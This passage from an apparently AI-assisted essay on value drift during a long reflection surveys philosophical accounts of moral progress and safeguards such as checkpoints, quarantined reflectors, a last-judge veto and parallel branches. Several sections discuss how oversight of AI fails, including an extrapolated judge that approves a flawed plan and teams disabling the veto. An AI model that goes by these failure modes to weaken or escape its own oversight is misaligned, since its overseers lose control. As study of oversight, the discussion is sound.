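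| Logical sequence | Does the later view follow from the earlier one, even if nobody planned it? | If nobody is born to rule another person, nobody is born to own one |
| Anticipation of its future | Did hints of the later view appear early? | In 1776 Lemuel Haynes, a free Black soldier, quoted the sentence against slavery |
| Conservative action upon its past | Does the later view protect what came before? | White men kept their political rights, though slaveholders lost what they called property |
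| Chronic vigour | Has the idea stayed active for a long time? | Campaigners have appealed to it for 250 years |

The widening does well, but the opposite reading might too. In 1857 Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled that Black Americans could not be citizens, and argued that the Declaration's framers had never meant to include them. His defenders could say that he preserved the original type, since the framers were asserting their own equality with the British. They could also point to the many signers who owned slaves as early signs of his view, and say that his view protected existing property. Racial segregation then lasted for about a century after slavery ended, which looks like vigour.

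The main objection to Newman's marks is that someone who already knows which outcome he prefers can make them fit it. Newman's own explanations leave plenty of room for this. He says a butterfly is a true development of a grub although they look nothing alike, while Rome became corrupt under Augustus although the old offices remained. He also says corruption is brief, but when a doctrine he considers unsound has lasted for centuries, he calls it "decay", which can be slow.

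Newman had a personal stake in the result. According to *Development of Doctrine*, by the Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales, he wrote the book in six months to clear his way to becoming a Catholic. The bishops add that he later replaced the word "tests" with the more cautious "notes", and that none of them is conclusive. Other scholars disagreed with him about the same history. According to Church Life Journal's *John Henry Newman and the Possibility of Doctrinal Corruption*, the historian Edward Gibbon and Newman's brother Francis saw one corruption after another, while Edward Pusey and Ignaz von Döllinger thought that serious corruption began only in the nineteenth century.

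A fairer test would hide the outcome from the judges. They could read what people believed in 1776 and several later versions of the idea, some real and some invented, and score each version on the marks. If judges who didn't know the history still agreed on the scores, the marks would be measuring something other than knowledge of the outcome.

Even then, they would measure whether an idea had kept its original character, not whether it was good. Newman accepts this. He thought that Lutheranism had turned into unbelief by an orderly series of steps, and he took this order as proof that unbelief was a faithful development of Luther's idea. By the same reasoning, the council that went from closing hen farms to ending all life on Earth would score well on logical sequence. It would fail on conservative action only if its founders had valued the hens' lives as well as their freedom from pain.

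### Asking the later self

Endorsement can't show which of the four people in the last section improved, even though it seems to avoid the need for a historian's judgment. If we asked them afterwards, all four would approve of how their values changed, because they would judge the change by the values it gave them.

This approval is weak evidence that someone's values improved. Suppose 95% of people whose values improve later approve of the change, as do 90% of people whose values become corrupt. If the two kinds of change are equally common, learning that someone approves raises the chance that her values improved from 50% to only 51%. Learning that she regrets the change lowers that chance from 50% to 33%. Regret is more informative because a change in values tends to prevent people from regretting it.

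Sometimes a person would approve of either of two opposite changes after going through it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* discusses parents who must decide, usually before their deaf child turns three, whether the child should have a cochlear implant. The child may grow up in a hearing community or a deaf one. The two lives are so different that an adult who had lived either one would struggle to say the other would have been better, so asking the adult can't settle what the parents should have done.

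Some defences of public policies also rely on later approval. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend "nudges", such as enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out, on the grounds that they leave people better off by their own judgment. This defence is reasonable for pensions, because saving changes few people's ultimate values. It is much weaker for a nudge that changes the values people use to judge it.

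### Asking the earlier self

Before a change, a person can judge it by standards it hasn't yet affected, but she may not know what the change would be like. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could learn only by having it and changes what she cares about at a basic level. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul (2019) imagines that Dracula offers you one chance to become a vampire. The vampires you consult love their new lives and tell you that no human can understand them. But vampires have a reputation for manipulation, and Dracula's bite may have twisted what they want.

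Paul thinks people face the same problem when deciding whether to have a first child. If the decision depends on what being a parent would be like for them, they lack the information they need, and friends can only tell them what it was like for someone else.

Several philosophers think Paul exaggerates this ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Elizabeth Harman, who points out that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling knows something about being a parent. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience that they can't describe. It seems rational to look without knowing what the experience is like. Paul replies that this choice would not be based on what the experience is like, and that people should rely on their own valuation, not other people's, when making important personal choices.

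The box is convincing because it doesn't change people's standards for a good experience. If it did, their reports would be as doubtful as the vampires'.

Giving the earlier self a veto would protect the altruist against the novel's influence, but it might also have kept the slaveholder from changing his mind. We can say that his refusal would have been mistaken and hers would not, but that judgment relies on our own views of slavery and egoism.

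Paul suggests that people can choose such an experience to discover who they will become. One objection is that this reason ignores the other people involved, such as the child. Wanting to discover what it will become would be an even worse reason for a council to transform itself before deciding what to do with other planets.

### Aspiration

Agnes Callard thinks people seldom change their values all at once, without first having some grasp of the new ones. Before having a child, for example, they may spend years imagining parenthood and watching other parents.

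*The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) starts from a dilemma adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a person's new value follows from her old ones, she has only worked out what she was already committed to. If it doesn't, the change looks like something that happened to her rather than something she did. Endorsing the new value in advance doesn't help, because she can judge it only by the values she already has.

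Callard's solution is that the later self sets the standard for the earlier one. Suppose a student wants to love classical music and pinches herself to stay awake at a concert. The pinching makes sense only as a step towards becoming someone who loves music and doesn't need to pinch herself, a process Callard calls aspiration. The student is trying to live up to a person she doesn't yet fully understand, and she hopes that this person would approve of her efforts.

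Callard's account of aspiration describes well how people come to love music or philosophy. But if the later self sets the standard, a corrupted later self would set it too. Callard avoids this by holding that people can aspire only to something good. On her view, a would-be gangster can be ambitious for money and power but can't aspire to be a gangster, because there is no real value for him to grasp. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard (2017) also acknowledges that some changes in values are for the worse, and assumes that the ones she discusses are for the better. Her theory therefore explains how growth is possible, but we would need to know which values are good before using it to recognise growth.

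In a review of Callard's *Aspiration*, Thomason (2019) adds that people may not know whether they are aspiring. Someone who takes up yoga may not be able to tell whether she is starting to enjoy it or only telling herself that she is, especially if her friends admire people who do yoga. A councillor who tries to care about fish because her colleagues do could be just as unsure.

People can fail at aspiration, which is often not true of later approval. Callard spent part of her twenties learning to value the life of a classicist, a career she now calls "brief and doomed". If many people try to acquire a value and some give up, the approval of those who continue is better evidence of growth than approval that nearly everyone eventually gives.

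### Trusting a future opinion

Philosophers have a more exact account of when to trust a future self about matters of fact. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle, according to which people should treat their future opinions as those of an expert. If a councillor knows she will be 80% sure tomorrow that crabs feel pain, she should be 80% sure today. If she thinks she is equally likely to end up 80% or 40% sure, she should now be 60% sure, which is the average.

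The principle is sensible if her future self will know everything she knows now and more. But *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects cases where following it would be a mistake. In one, from David Christensen, you are about to take a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. In another, from William Talbott, you are eating spaghetti but know that you will later forget the meal. You will remember only that you have spaghetti one night in ten, so you will be only 10% sure that you had it tonight. Neither prediction is a reason to change your mind now. Van Fraassen (1995) compares such cases to that of Ulysses, who knew in advance that the Sirens' song would disorder his mind.

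Van Fraassen defended the principle by showing that anyone who violates it would accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. Briggs replies that accepting those bets reveals a person's doubt about her future reasoning, not an inconsistency in her current beliefs.

Briggs shows that the original principle holds for someone who is certain that she will receive only true evidence and respond to it correctly. Everyone else should correct for the distortion they expect:

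confidence now, on learning that it will later be *r* = *r* − *D*

Here *D* is the average amount by which *r* will exceed what her future evidence supports, judged by her present standards.

Suppose a councillor is 50% sure that fish feel pain and is about to spend a year with people who keep them. A reliable forecaster tells her that she will come home 90% sure. She thinks there is a 70% chance that she will have seen good evidence, which would justify being 90% sure. She thinks there is a 30% chance that she will only have grown fond of the fish, which would justify no change because it would happen whether or not they feel pain. She should now be 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78% sure. The expected distortion *D* is 90% − 78%, or 12 percentage points.

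The formula follows from the rules of probability alone, so she can't use it to find out where the 70% comes from. In Briggs's example of a change in standards, an agnostic is thinking of studying at a university where the professors believe that people may choose what to believe, and she expects to leave it 90% sure that God exists. She should already be 90% sure if she thinks the university would teach her to notice a kind of evidence she has been missing, but she should ignore the prediction if she thinks studying there would ruin her judgment.

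### Does the rule work for values?

A change in what someone wants may have several parts. In working notes on the subject, Brewer distinguishes correcting a factual mistake, clarifying a concept, and changing something deeper. Brewer is comfortable with factual corrections and greater consistency, but is unsure about using a magic wand to adopt all future values at once, despite expecting them to be better.

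Suppose a councillor would now spend 10% of the farm budget on making hens comfortable, but expects to want to spend 50% in ten years. If she expects this because she will learn how badly hens suffer, she should want to spend more now, for the same reason that she should become more confident about the fish.

The formula is much less helpful if her ultimate values will change but she will learn no new facts. To find *D*, she has to ask what her present standards would support given everything she will learn. The answer is still 10%, so the other 40 points are all distortion and she should ignore her future self completely. If her later self's standards count instead, as Callard holds, there is no distortion and she should defer to her future self completely. The councillor hoped to use the formula to decide whose standards count, but she has to decide that before she can use it.

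Moral realism offers a way out because, if there is a truth about how much hens matter, the councillor can be uncertain about it and her future self may have better evidence. She can then use the formula as she did for fish, although she has to estimate how likely the order of the arguments, her own interests and her colleagues are to mislead her. A subjectivist who appeals to idealised values can give a similar answer, since the councillor may be unsure what she would value after ideal reflection, and her future view is some evidence of that.

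On a simpler form of subjectivism, values are more like tastes. A woman of 20 may expect to prefer quiet evenings at 60, but this gives her no reason to stay at home tonight, and neither her younger nor her older self is mistaken.

### What theories of moral progress count as progress

If neither self can settle the matter alone, we might look for a standard independent of both. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell describe several kinds of moral progress in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). People may live up to standards they already hold, stop condemning harmless things such as lending money at interest, or start condemning harmful things they used to accept. Buchanan and Powell focus on inclusion, where people recognise the moral standing of those they had excluded. They argue that people tend to become more inclusive when they are safe and less so when they face threats such as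 disease or violent competition.

They don't think every widening of concern is progress, so they don't have to say that the imaginary Armstrong who came to value rocks made progress. But this means we have to know who deserves to be included before we can say whether including them is progress, and the council began reflecting because it didn't know whether hens deserved to be included.

In *Moral Progress* (2021), Philip Kitcher tries to explain moral progress without relying on a final answer. He compares ethics to medicine, where doctors can tell that a vaccine is an advance without a picture of perfect health. In his view, ethics likewise progresses by solving problems. He would decide whether something is a moral problem, and whether a change would solve it, by asking what everyone affected would accept in a well-informed discussion in which they all took one another's needs seriously.

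This helps with slavery, because enslaved people could say what was wrong with it and would never have accepted it in such a discussion. It helps less with hens, since someone would have to speak for them, and the choice of spokesperson could determine the result.

### Each generation marks its own work

A more general objection, raised in the section on convergence, is that each generation judges the past by its own values. The random walk from the section on drift shows how strong an illusion of progress this could create. Suppose a council's view of hens moves one step at random in each generation, and the present councillors judge earlier views by how close they are to their own. The view from 100 generations ago is typically about 10 steps away, the view from 25 generations ago about 5, and the view from 4 generations ago about 2. The councillors would see their ancestors gradually approaching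 the truth, although nothing had guided the change, and they would see the same thing if the walk had gone the other way.

Some judgments of progress survive this objection because they don't depend only on present values. Slaveholders often claimed that the people they held were content, which was false whatever moral standards we apply. Enslaved people also condemned slavery at the time, so later generations didn't invent the verdict against it.

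Hens don't make moral judgments, but their behavior can show what they want. Researchers have found that a hen about to lay will push through a heavy door to reach a nest. A council in any century could repeat the experiment and get the same result, but it would still have to decide how much the hen's wish should count.

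## Safeguards that use small steps, checkpoints and parallel reflectors

A council can repeat the experiment with the hen and the door, but it can't check its ultimate values that way. It could instead organise its reflection so that it is more likely to notice bad changes in its values and can undo them. Most proposals for doing this involve digital minds, because people could copy, store and restart them.

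### Small steps

Carlsmith worried that ordinary Joe cannot tell whether galaxy Joe is wiser or just different. Paul Christiano, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, suggested getting from one to the other by "little baby steps", with people at each step approving the next. Hardly anyone would refuse the early steps, such as removing the risk of extinction or ending some kinds of destructive conflict. People in that safer position could probably choose the next step better than we can. Another commenter gave a more everyday example, in which a cold and tired philosopher starts by getting warm and rested, and later organises a conference.

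Christiano (2012) had already worked out a detailed process of this kind in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, where he tried to specify a goal for an AI without listing what is valuable. The goal depends on what a hypothetical person with a computer's help would conclude after long reflection. He believed it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't consider it an adequate way to control AI.

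Small steps help avoid changes too large for anyone to evaluate. A councillor can judge whether she would think better after a good night's sleep, but she has no idea what she would want if her brain were the size of a galaxy.

How safe this is depends on how often a bad step gets through. Suppose the council makes 100 small changes to how its members think, and each time has a 1% chance of approving one that corrupts them. The chance of at least one such mistake is 63%. Halving the size of the steps doesn't help if the council then needs 200 of them, each with half the risk, because the total is still 63%. But if every change also makes the councillors better at spotting bad ones, so that the risk halves each time, the total stays below 2% however many changes they make. Christiano hopes for something like this. But the risk could also grow with each change, since a councillor with slightly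 corrupted values may be worse at noticing the next corruption.

Christiano himself expected the simple version to stop helping after a few steps. Once people have fixed the most urgent and obvious problems, they again face hard questions about how best to idealise themselves. He added that even the early steps involve value judgments, because people have conflicting desires and a change that looks harmless may strengthen one of them against the others. In a group, such a change may shift the balance of power. For example, giving every councillor a perfect memory would favour those who argue from precedent.

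Small steps also don't prevent a chain of approved changes like Armstrong's. One of Carlsmith's readers said he would trust an altered version of himself more than his present self, but only while it stayed within the range of minds that evolution has produced, because human instincts may fail outside that range. This limit would rule out galaxy Joe but wouldn't stop Armstrong, who could have reasoned his way to valuing rocks with an ordinary brain.

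### Checkpoints

To catch a chain like this, someone has to compare its latest link with the first. A checkpoint, which is a stored earlier state of a mind, group or text, makes that comparison possible. Written records are a weak form of checkpoint because they can't answer new questions, as a stored mind could. Finnveden and colleagues point out that nobody can work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about dilemmas that new technology has created, because they didn't write down enough of their views.

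*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how saved checkpoints could limit value drift in emulations, which are software copies of human brains. Someone saves an emulation whose motives are known from long psychological testing, staged situations and direct observation of its software. Copies of it then do the work. Each copy runs for a short period and is replaced by a fresh one from the same saved state before its experiences can change its values.

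This would be very effective against drift. A mind that took one random step a year would typically be 100 steps from its starting point after ten thousand years, but no more than five if the council restored it every 25 years. Restoring minds would also undo the effects of social pressure and ideological capture, as long as the council stored them before either began.

But a mind that forgets everything every 25 years can't learn much about hens. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some minds that learn for a long time and having them checked by others that know less and reset more often. The checkers might not understand everything an experienced mind did, but they could stop it from doing anything catastrophic. For high-stakes decisions, an institution could start up an original mind and tell it only what it needs to judge the case.

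MacAskill's essay on path dependence for Forethought applies this to an AI that enforces a constitution. The goals of the AI's successors might change as they learn, so the society reloads the original AI to check them. He compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

That comparison also shows the danger, since many Americans would not want Madison, who held slaves, to have the last word on what the Constitution means. Checkpoints preserve bad values as well as good ones, and Shulman notes that a government could use them either to protect a liberal democratic constitution or to make a totalitarian state permanent. Finnveden and colleagues warn that their methods would suppress all changes in values, including those that come from learning and reflection. They add that frequently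 resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems. Shulman imagines emulations that consent to their own deletion, but a council made up only of those who would consent would exclude everyone who cares more about their own survival.

### Who judges the checkpoint?

Suppose the council stores a founder and wakes her two thousand years later to ask whether its plan for other planets is a corruption of what she stood for. She can't understand the plan without learning a good deal of science and philosophy, which may change her values. If she then agrees with the council, it has to work out whether good reasons persuaded her or she went wrong in the same way the council may have.

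Finnveden and colleagues suggest three signs that new information has caused drift rather than a proper response:

- The later view plainly contradicts something the original mind stated clearly.
- A short and accurate summary of the later view would convince a less informed version that it breaks a rule she never wanted anyone to break.
- The verdict depends on something that the judges themselves consider irrelevant, such as the order in which they heard the arguments.

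The last of these is the most useful, because the council can test for it without deciding whose values are right. The other two give the earlier self a lot of authority. For example, if a founder had clearly stated that only humans matter, any later concern for hens would count as drift.

Yudkowsky imagines Americans from 1800 judging the America of 2000. He thinks abolitionists would be glad that slavery had ended, but most would recoil from marriages between black and white people, and some might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to such marriages. He expects something about the distant future to horrify us too, however good that future is.

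An ignorant judge could therefore veto a lot of growth. Suppose the council proposes 100 changes to its values, of which 70 are growth and 30 are corruption. The founder rejects 27 of the corrupt changes, but also 42 of the good ones because they also look strange to her. Of the 31 changes that survive, 28 are growth. The share of growth has risen from 70% to about 90%, but the council has lost most of the moral progress it could have made.

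The council would do better to treat her rejection as an objection it must answer. If patient explanation won her over to half of the good changes she had rejected, and to three of the corrupt ones, 55 changes would survive, 49 of them good. That share, 89%, is almost the same as before, but the council would have kept 70% of the good changes instead of 40%. This depends on good changes being easier to explain to her than corrupt ones. If the council's members were as persuasive as the AI systems in recent experiments, she might accept nearly every change.

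Someone could check how the council briefed her, but then someone else would have to check that person. Carlsmith describes this regress in the essay that introduced galaxy Joe. If ten copies of him must think for a thousand years before approving each step of his reasoning, he asks why not require a hundred copies, or a billion years, with more copies to supervise those. He pictures an army of ghostly Joes who can never move because they always need more supervisors. A council can stop the regress at some level, as courts do, but it can't claim that this level is infallible.

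### Quarantine

Some ideas may be dangerous to consider, such as a novel that could turn altruists into egoists. But a council of reflectors that refused to examine any of them might miss something important. Carlsmith imagines a "ghost civilisation" of copies of himself, outside the ordinary world, with unlimited time to explore. When one copy tries something that could lead him astray, many others supervise and support him.

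One of his readers worked this out in more detail. A supervisor asks many copies to enter a secure room, then locks it. Inside, the copies follow a risky line of thought and write down their conclusion. The supervisor may read it only if every copy passes a lie-detector test while stating that they came across no idea that harms whoever thinks about it. The copies would live well, even if they never influenced anything outside the room again.

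Requiring every explorer to pass makes the test stricter. Suppose all ten explorers adopt a doctrine and learn from it to hide their belief, and the lie detector has an independent 20% chance of catching each one. It then has an 89% chance of catching at least one. Requiring all ten to pass also causes more false alarms. If each honest explorer has an independent 5% chance of failing, at least one of ten will fail on 40% of attempts, which blocks a harmless conclusion.

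The larger weakness is that a lie detector finds only lies. If the novel had turned an altruist into an egoist, she could sincerely say that nothing had harmed her. It would be better to ask the explorers the same questions about their values before and after they read it. If the explorers were digital minds, the supervisors might not have to ask. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that supervisors could monitor certain parts of a mind's thinking and notice a large change in its goals without seeing the argument that caused it. Either method would show that the novel had changed the explorers, but not whether the change was growth.

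The supervisors also have to decide how much to release. If they release only the conclusion, for example that the council should stop caring about hens, the council cannot tell whether the explorers had a good reason for it. If they release the argument, it may sway the council as it swayed the explorers. They could show it to a few people at a time and watch for the same effect. Finnveden and colleagues suggest this for testers who might be corrupted by what they test. Even if only a few testers notice that something is wrong, they can raise the alarm and have the others restored.

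A sufficiently frightened institution could go further and use simple AI systems to recognise troubling arguments and keep them away from everyone. Finnveden and colleagues observe that even an incoherent set of values could survive this way, because nobody would make enough philosophical progress to expose the incoherence. Blocking that progress would defeat the purpose of a long reflection.

### A final veto

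The safeguards described so far operate during reflection. Yudkowsky considered adding one at the end of coherent extrapolated volition, though he wasn't sure it would be necessary. A "last judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, would review the predicted outcome before the machine acted on it, and could only approve or reject it. The judge could prevent a disaster but not ask for a different future.

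The restriction is meant to stop the judge, or whoever appoints him, from taking over the world. But someone who can veto repeatedly can keep refusing until he gets an outcome he likes. Suppose one possible outcome in twenty would give the judge exactly what he personally wants, and each refusal produces a new outcome at random. He has a 14% chance of seeing such an outcome in three attempts and a 99% chance in a hundred. Yudkowsky would therefore let the programmers try about three designs. Choosing among three options conveys about 1.6 bits of information, which is his measure of how much influence they would have over the future.

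The judge faces the founder's difficulty in a harder form, because he gets no second opinion and must decide about everything at once. In Yudkowsky's example, humanity's extrapolated wishes let infants develop into something other than human adults. The judge sees the weeping parents, reads the wise philosophical justifications, and must decide whether to shut the machine down. He could veto moral progress by shutting it down or approve a horror by letting it run.

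One response is to make the judge wiser before he reviews the plan, by predicting what he would think after reflection. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* argues that this can defeat the purpose. Suppose the designers have misunderstood what a human mind is, and build both the plan and the improved judge on the same mistake. They try to extrapolate a man called Steve, but they start from something that isn't quite Steve. The resulting judge understands exactly what has gone wrong. But it also knows that it doesn't come from a human, so it feels it has no right to interfere with what humans have started, and it approves the plan. The real Steve would have objected if he had understood the problem, but he doesn't understand it.

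The example is contrived, but the general point is sound. The same essay shows that a natural precaution, requiring the improved judge to approve of the process that produced him, could make things worse. This requirement would favour minds that approve of any process that produces them. It would also exclude a judge who had noticed a flaw in the process, even though he is the one the designers most need if their plan has the same flaw.

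People may also remove the veto. A reckless team might think its plan too obviously right to need one. A careful team whose judge kept refusing might conclude that the veto was broken, and disable it because a rival was about to launch something worse. The essay compares the last judge to a seatbelt, which makes a sensible driver safer but endangers one who believes it protects him in every kind of crash.

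### Parallel branches

A council could let many copies of the same mind reflect separately and see whether they agree, rather than rely on a single judge. Finnveden and colleagues propose giving the copies the evidence and arguments in different orders, then having them compare conclusions. The copies could also advise on how to brief further copies. The procedure is meant to reduce path dependence and drift, and Finnveden and colleagues expect it to remove much of the arbitrariness, but not all of it.

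A majority vote reduces the effect of random drift, which tends to cancel out across copies, but it is less effective against order effects. Suppose 100 copies of a councillor consider whether to protect wild animals. Of the 50 that start by considering pet dogs, 45 vote for protection. Of the 50 that start with mosquitoes, only 20 do. Protection wins by 65 votes to 35, but if the chair had started 80 of the copies with mosquitoes, the vote would have been a tie. The gap between 90% and 40% is the useful result, because the council can see from it that the councillor's view depends heavily on which animal she considers first. Yudkowsky would treat such a gap as a reason to leave options open where the predictions of what people want don't converge.

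Agreement is harder to interpret. Suppose five branches each answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, all five are wrong about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵) and all five are right about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). So when all five agree, they are wrong about 1.4% of the time, compared with 30% for a single branch.

If a question has only two possible answers, branches that get it wrong always make the same mistake. If there were ten equally likely wrong answers, all five branches would choose the same wrong one only about once in four million attempts. Agreement on a detailed answer is therefore better evidence than agreement on a yes or no, unless something draws the branches towards one particular mistake, as contentment does with the lotus-eaters.

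A common-mode error is a mistake that independent-looking reflectors share. Suppose that in 10% of cases a flaw common to all the branches gives every one of them the wrong answer, and that in the other 90% they make independent errors as before:

| | Independent errors only | With a shared flaw in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| One branch is wrong | 30% | 37% |
| The majority of 5 branches is wrong | 16% | 25% |
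| The majority of 101 branches is wrong | under 0.01% | 10% |
| 5 branches agree: chance they are wrong | 1.4% | 40% |
| 20 branches agree: chance they are wrong | almost zero | 99% |

No number of extra branches can bring the error below 10%. The last two rows are more surprising, because twenty branches that are each wrong 30% of the time would hardly ever all be right. If they agree, the most likely explanation is the shared flaw. Unanimity is less suspicious when the branches are more reliable. If each were wrong only 1% of the time apart from the flaw, a unanimous verdict from 20 would be wrong about 12% of the time, and greater reliability could not bring that below 10%.

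The error rates of real reflectors aren't known, so a council couldn't calculate these figures for itself. It could still check whether its branches agree more than they should. If 20 copies of a councillor usually disagree about hard questions but all conclude that hens don't matter, they may have found an unusually clear argument, or they may share a bias. The copies share everything she wanted or believed before she was copied, so if she owned cattle, that interest could influence them all.

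Reducing the shared flaw would do more good than adding copies. Branches that began with different people, such as a cattle farmer, a Buddhist monk and a marine biologist, would have fewer mistakes in common than copies of any one of them. If this reduced the shared flaw from 10% of cases to 2%, a majority vote among many branches would be wrong about 2% of the time. The branches would also need to reach their verdicts before comparing them, or the others could follow an early answer. But a council can recruit people who think differently only if there are still such people in its society.

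## Safeguards that protect debate across a society

A society can lose its variety of views even if nobody reasons badly. When groups compete for power, those whose beliefs help them win tend to grow at the expense of the others. A council that later looks for people who care about crabs, for example, may find none left.

### Securing a share before reflecting

In 2021 Christiano proposed separating deliberation from competition. Deliberation includes learning about the world, thinking about what we want and settling disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. His argument has five steps:

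1. Competition pushes people to become good at winning. They adopt the ideologies that spread best and delegate decisions to whichever AI systems are available first.
2. Deliberation lets people become who they want to be and hold views they really believe.
3. AI will probably make competition faster and more complex, which could derail deliberation.
4. Rivals could agree to stop competing while they reflect, but they would have to halt even economic growth that might give one side an advantage.
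5. They could instead let AI systems compete for them and keep them safe. People would reflect at their own pace, then tell the AIs how to use whatever they had gained.

Suppose a party of egg farmers and a party of hen protectors are fighting for control of the planets. A member who admits that the other side has a point weakens her own party, so both parties reward members who are persuasive and never change their minds. If each party already had a secure share of the planets, she could change her mind without weakening her party.

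The plan requires AI systems that reliably do what their owners want. Christiano also admits that the plan doesn't solve the problem of persuasion, which is part of both deliberation and competition. People need to hear one another's arguments, but each side has a motive to mislead the other. Each also has a motive to make itself smarter sooner than it would like, so that it can't be manipulated. The parties could reflect separately for a long time, but when they met again, neither would know whether the other had become hostile.

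Timing is another difficulty. Parties that don't know who will win have good reason to agree to treat each other well. If they talk slowly while their AIs compete at full speed, the winner may be obvious before they reach an agreement. Christiano suggests that they could quickly agree to avoid finding out who is winning until they have settled the other terms.

### Would the separation last?

One objection is that competition would continue to select among values. A group that wants its successors to share its values has to spend time and money checking that they do, so a group that doesn't mind what its successors value can expand faster. Suppose two groups start with equal resources, and the careful one grows by 4% a year while the careless one grows by 5%. The careful group has 28% of their combined resources after a century and less than 1% after five centuries.

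This objection is strongest while some resources are unclaimed. If the groups had already divided everything and could enforce the division, the careless group couldn't expand into the careful group's share. But the groups would then have to decide who owns the planets before they reflected on what to do with them. Stocker and Hanson raised the same problem for the long reflection as a whole.

A secure share also protects bad values. Under Christiano's plan, a community with terrible habits of reasoning would keep its planets. He concedes Larks's point that competition helps to hold bad reasoning in check. He guessed that humanity would lose about 10% of the future's potential value through avoidable failures of deliberation, and that competition might halve this loss. He guessed that another 10% would be lost through failures that are harder to avoid, which competition mostly wouldn't prevent.

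Wei Dai thought the loss could easily exceed half. He suggested that good standards of reasoning spread largely because societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to catch up with richer neighbours. People also argue partly to show that they are intelligent or loyal, and nobody knows how they would argue once AIs competed on their behalf. Christiano replied that he saw little evidence of permanent decline. These are guesses, but much depends on whether people would correct their mistakes when nothing forced them to. Christiano would restrict some binding commitments. This could stop people from making a mistaken view permanent before they had a chance to correct it.

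### Keeping rival views alive

Another safeguard is to keep several views in use until people know enough to choose between them. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman imagines four medical researchers comparing a new treatment with a familiar one. Their estimates of the chance that the new one is better are 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each uses the treatment she considers better, so only the last two try the new one. The new treatment is better, but there is a 16% chance that both get misleading results.

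If that happens and all four share their results, even the most confident researcher's estimate falls to 46%. They all return to the old treatment and never discover their mistake, because using the old treatment gives them no evidence about the new one. If the most confident researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have been about 56% sure and would have run another trial.

Zollman then simulated larger groups, running each arrangement 10,000 times. Researchers arranged in a ring, who heard only from their two neighbours, chose the better treatment more often than researchers who heard from everyone, but they took much longer. In a 2010 paper he found that stubborn researchers could also keep alternatives under consideration. But researchers who were both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree at all, and he concluded that diversity helps only if it is temporary.

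Zollman's real-world example was stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, partly because its stain doesn't show the relevant species well. Most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, though that idea turned out to be right. Scholars who later analysed the medical literature argue that this case doesn't show any harm from sharing results too freely.

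*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that limiting communication helps only when a group is small, has little data and is comparing nearly equal options. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers, the ring network's advantage over the fully connected one fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, fully connected groups were right 99.12% of the time and took about 20 rounds, while rings were right every time but took 1,977.

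Moral questions may well fall within the narrow range where the effect appears, since evidence about them is scarce. But the model assumes that people who try an option can observe how well it works. Doctors can see when patients fail to recover, but a council that decides hens don't matter gets no comparable sign that it is wrong. The model's simplest point, that nobody looks for better arguments for a view once everyone has abandoned it, carries over best to moral questions.

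Other models also suggest that more contact isn't always better. Zollman (2012), in *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus*, found that more contact sometimes, but not always, helps people who disagree reach agreement and the truth. Ferrari, Lammers and Wenmackers, in *How the Structure of Scientific Communities Could Affect the Public Uptake*, found that when people are unbiased, a highly connected scientific community makes the public less likely to favour the correct theory.

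Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies than ignoring good data. People could require more evidence before settling a question, or some could keep investigating the less promising option. If the council reserved 5% of its studies for views it has rejected, then after 2,000 studies it would have 100 about those views instead of none, and those 100 could be enough to expose a mistake.

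People can also keep more than one theory in mind. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulated eighteenth-century chemists choosing between two theories of burning. In one, burning things release a substance called phlogiston, and in the other, they take in oxygen. Half the chemists observed how much gas a burning object absorbed, and half observed how its weight changed. All began with no preference between the theories. When they shared only what each theory predicted, those who observed gas came to favour phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen.

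If councillors discuss only what would follow if hens mattered, they too could fail to learn how convinced their colleagues are, or why. But announcing who supports what can start a cascade, so councillors should form their own views before they compare them.

### Dissent, exit and secret ballots

People can work on rejected views only if they can afford to. A council could guarantee dissenters their seats and salaries, and publish their objections alongside its verdicts. It would have to watch for abuse. Tobacco companies paid for research that helped them delay action on smoking, and a permanent, well-paid office for defending hen cages could similarly help egg farmers delay reform.

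Appointing someone to disagree may achieve little if nobody takes them seriously. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (2026) describes an experiment that introduced temporary dissent into groups of AI models, all now outdated. The dissent helped with one model, but with another it helped only when the group revised its beliefs as well as its statements. A council could test whether its members' beliefs change by asking them privately, before and after each debate, how confident they are.

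Dissenters who can't persuade the council might leave and live by their own views. A footnote in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* lists several versions of this idea. Robert Nozick imagined communities that pursue different utopias, where anyone may leave and no community may impose its utopia on others. Scott Alexander's "Archipelago" is similar, and so is MacAskill's "morally exploratory world", in which people's free choices are supposed to make the best societies win out over time.

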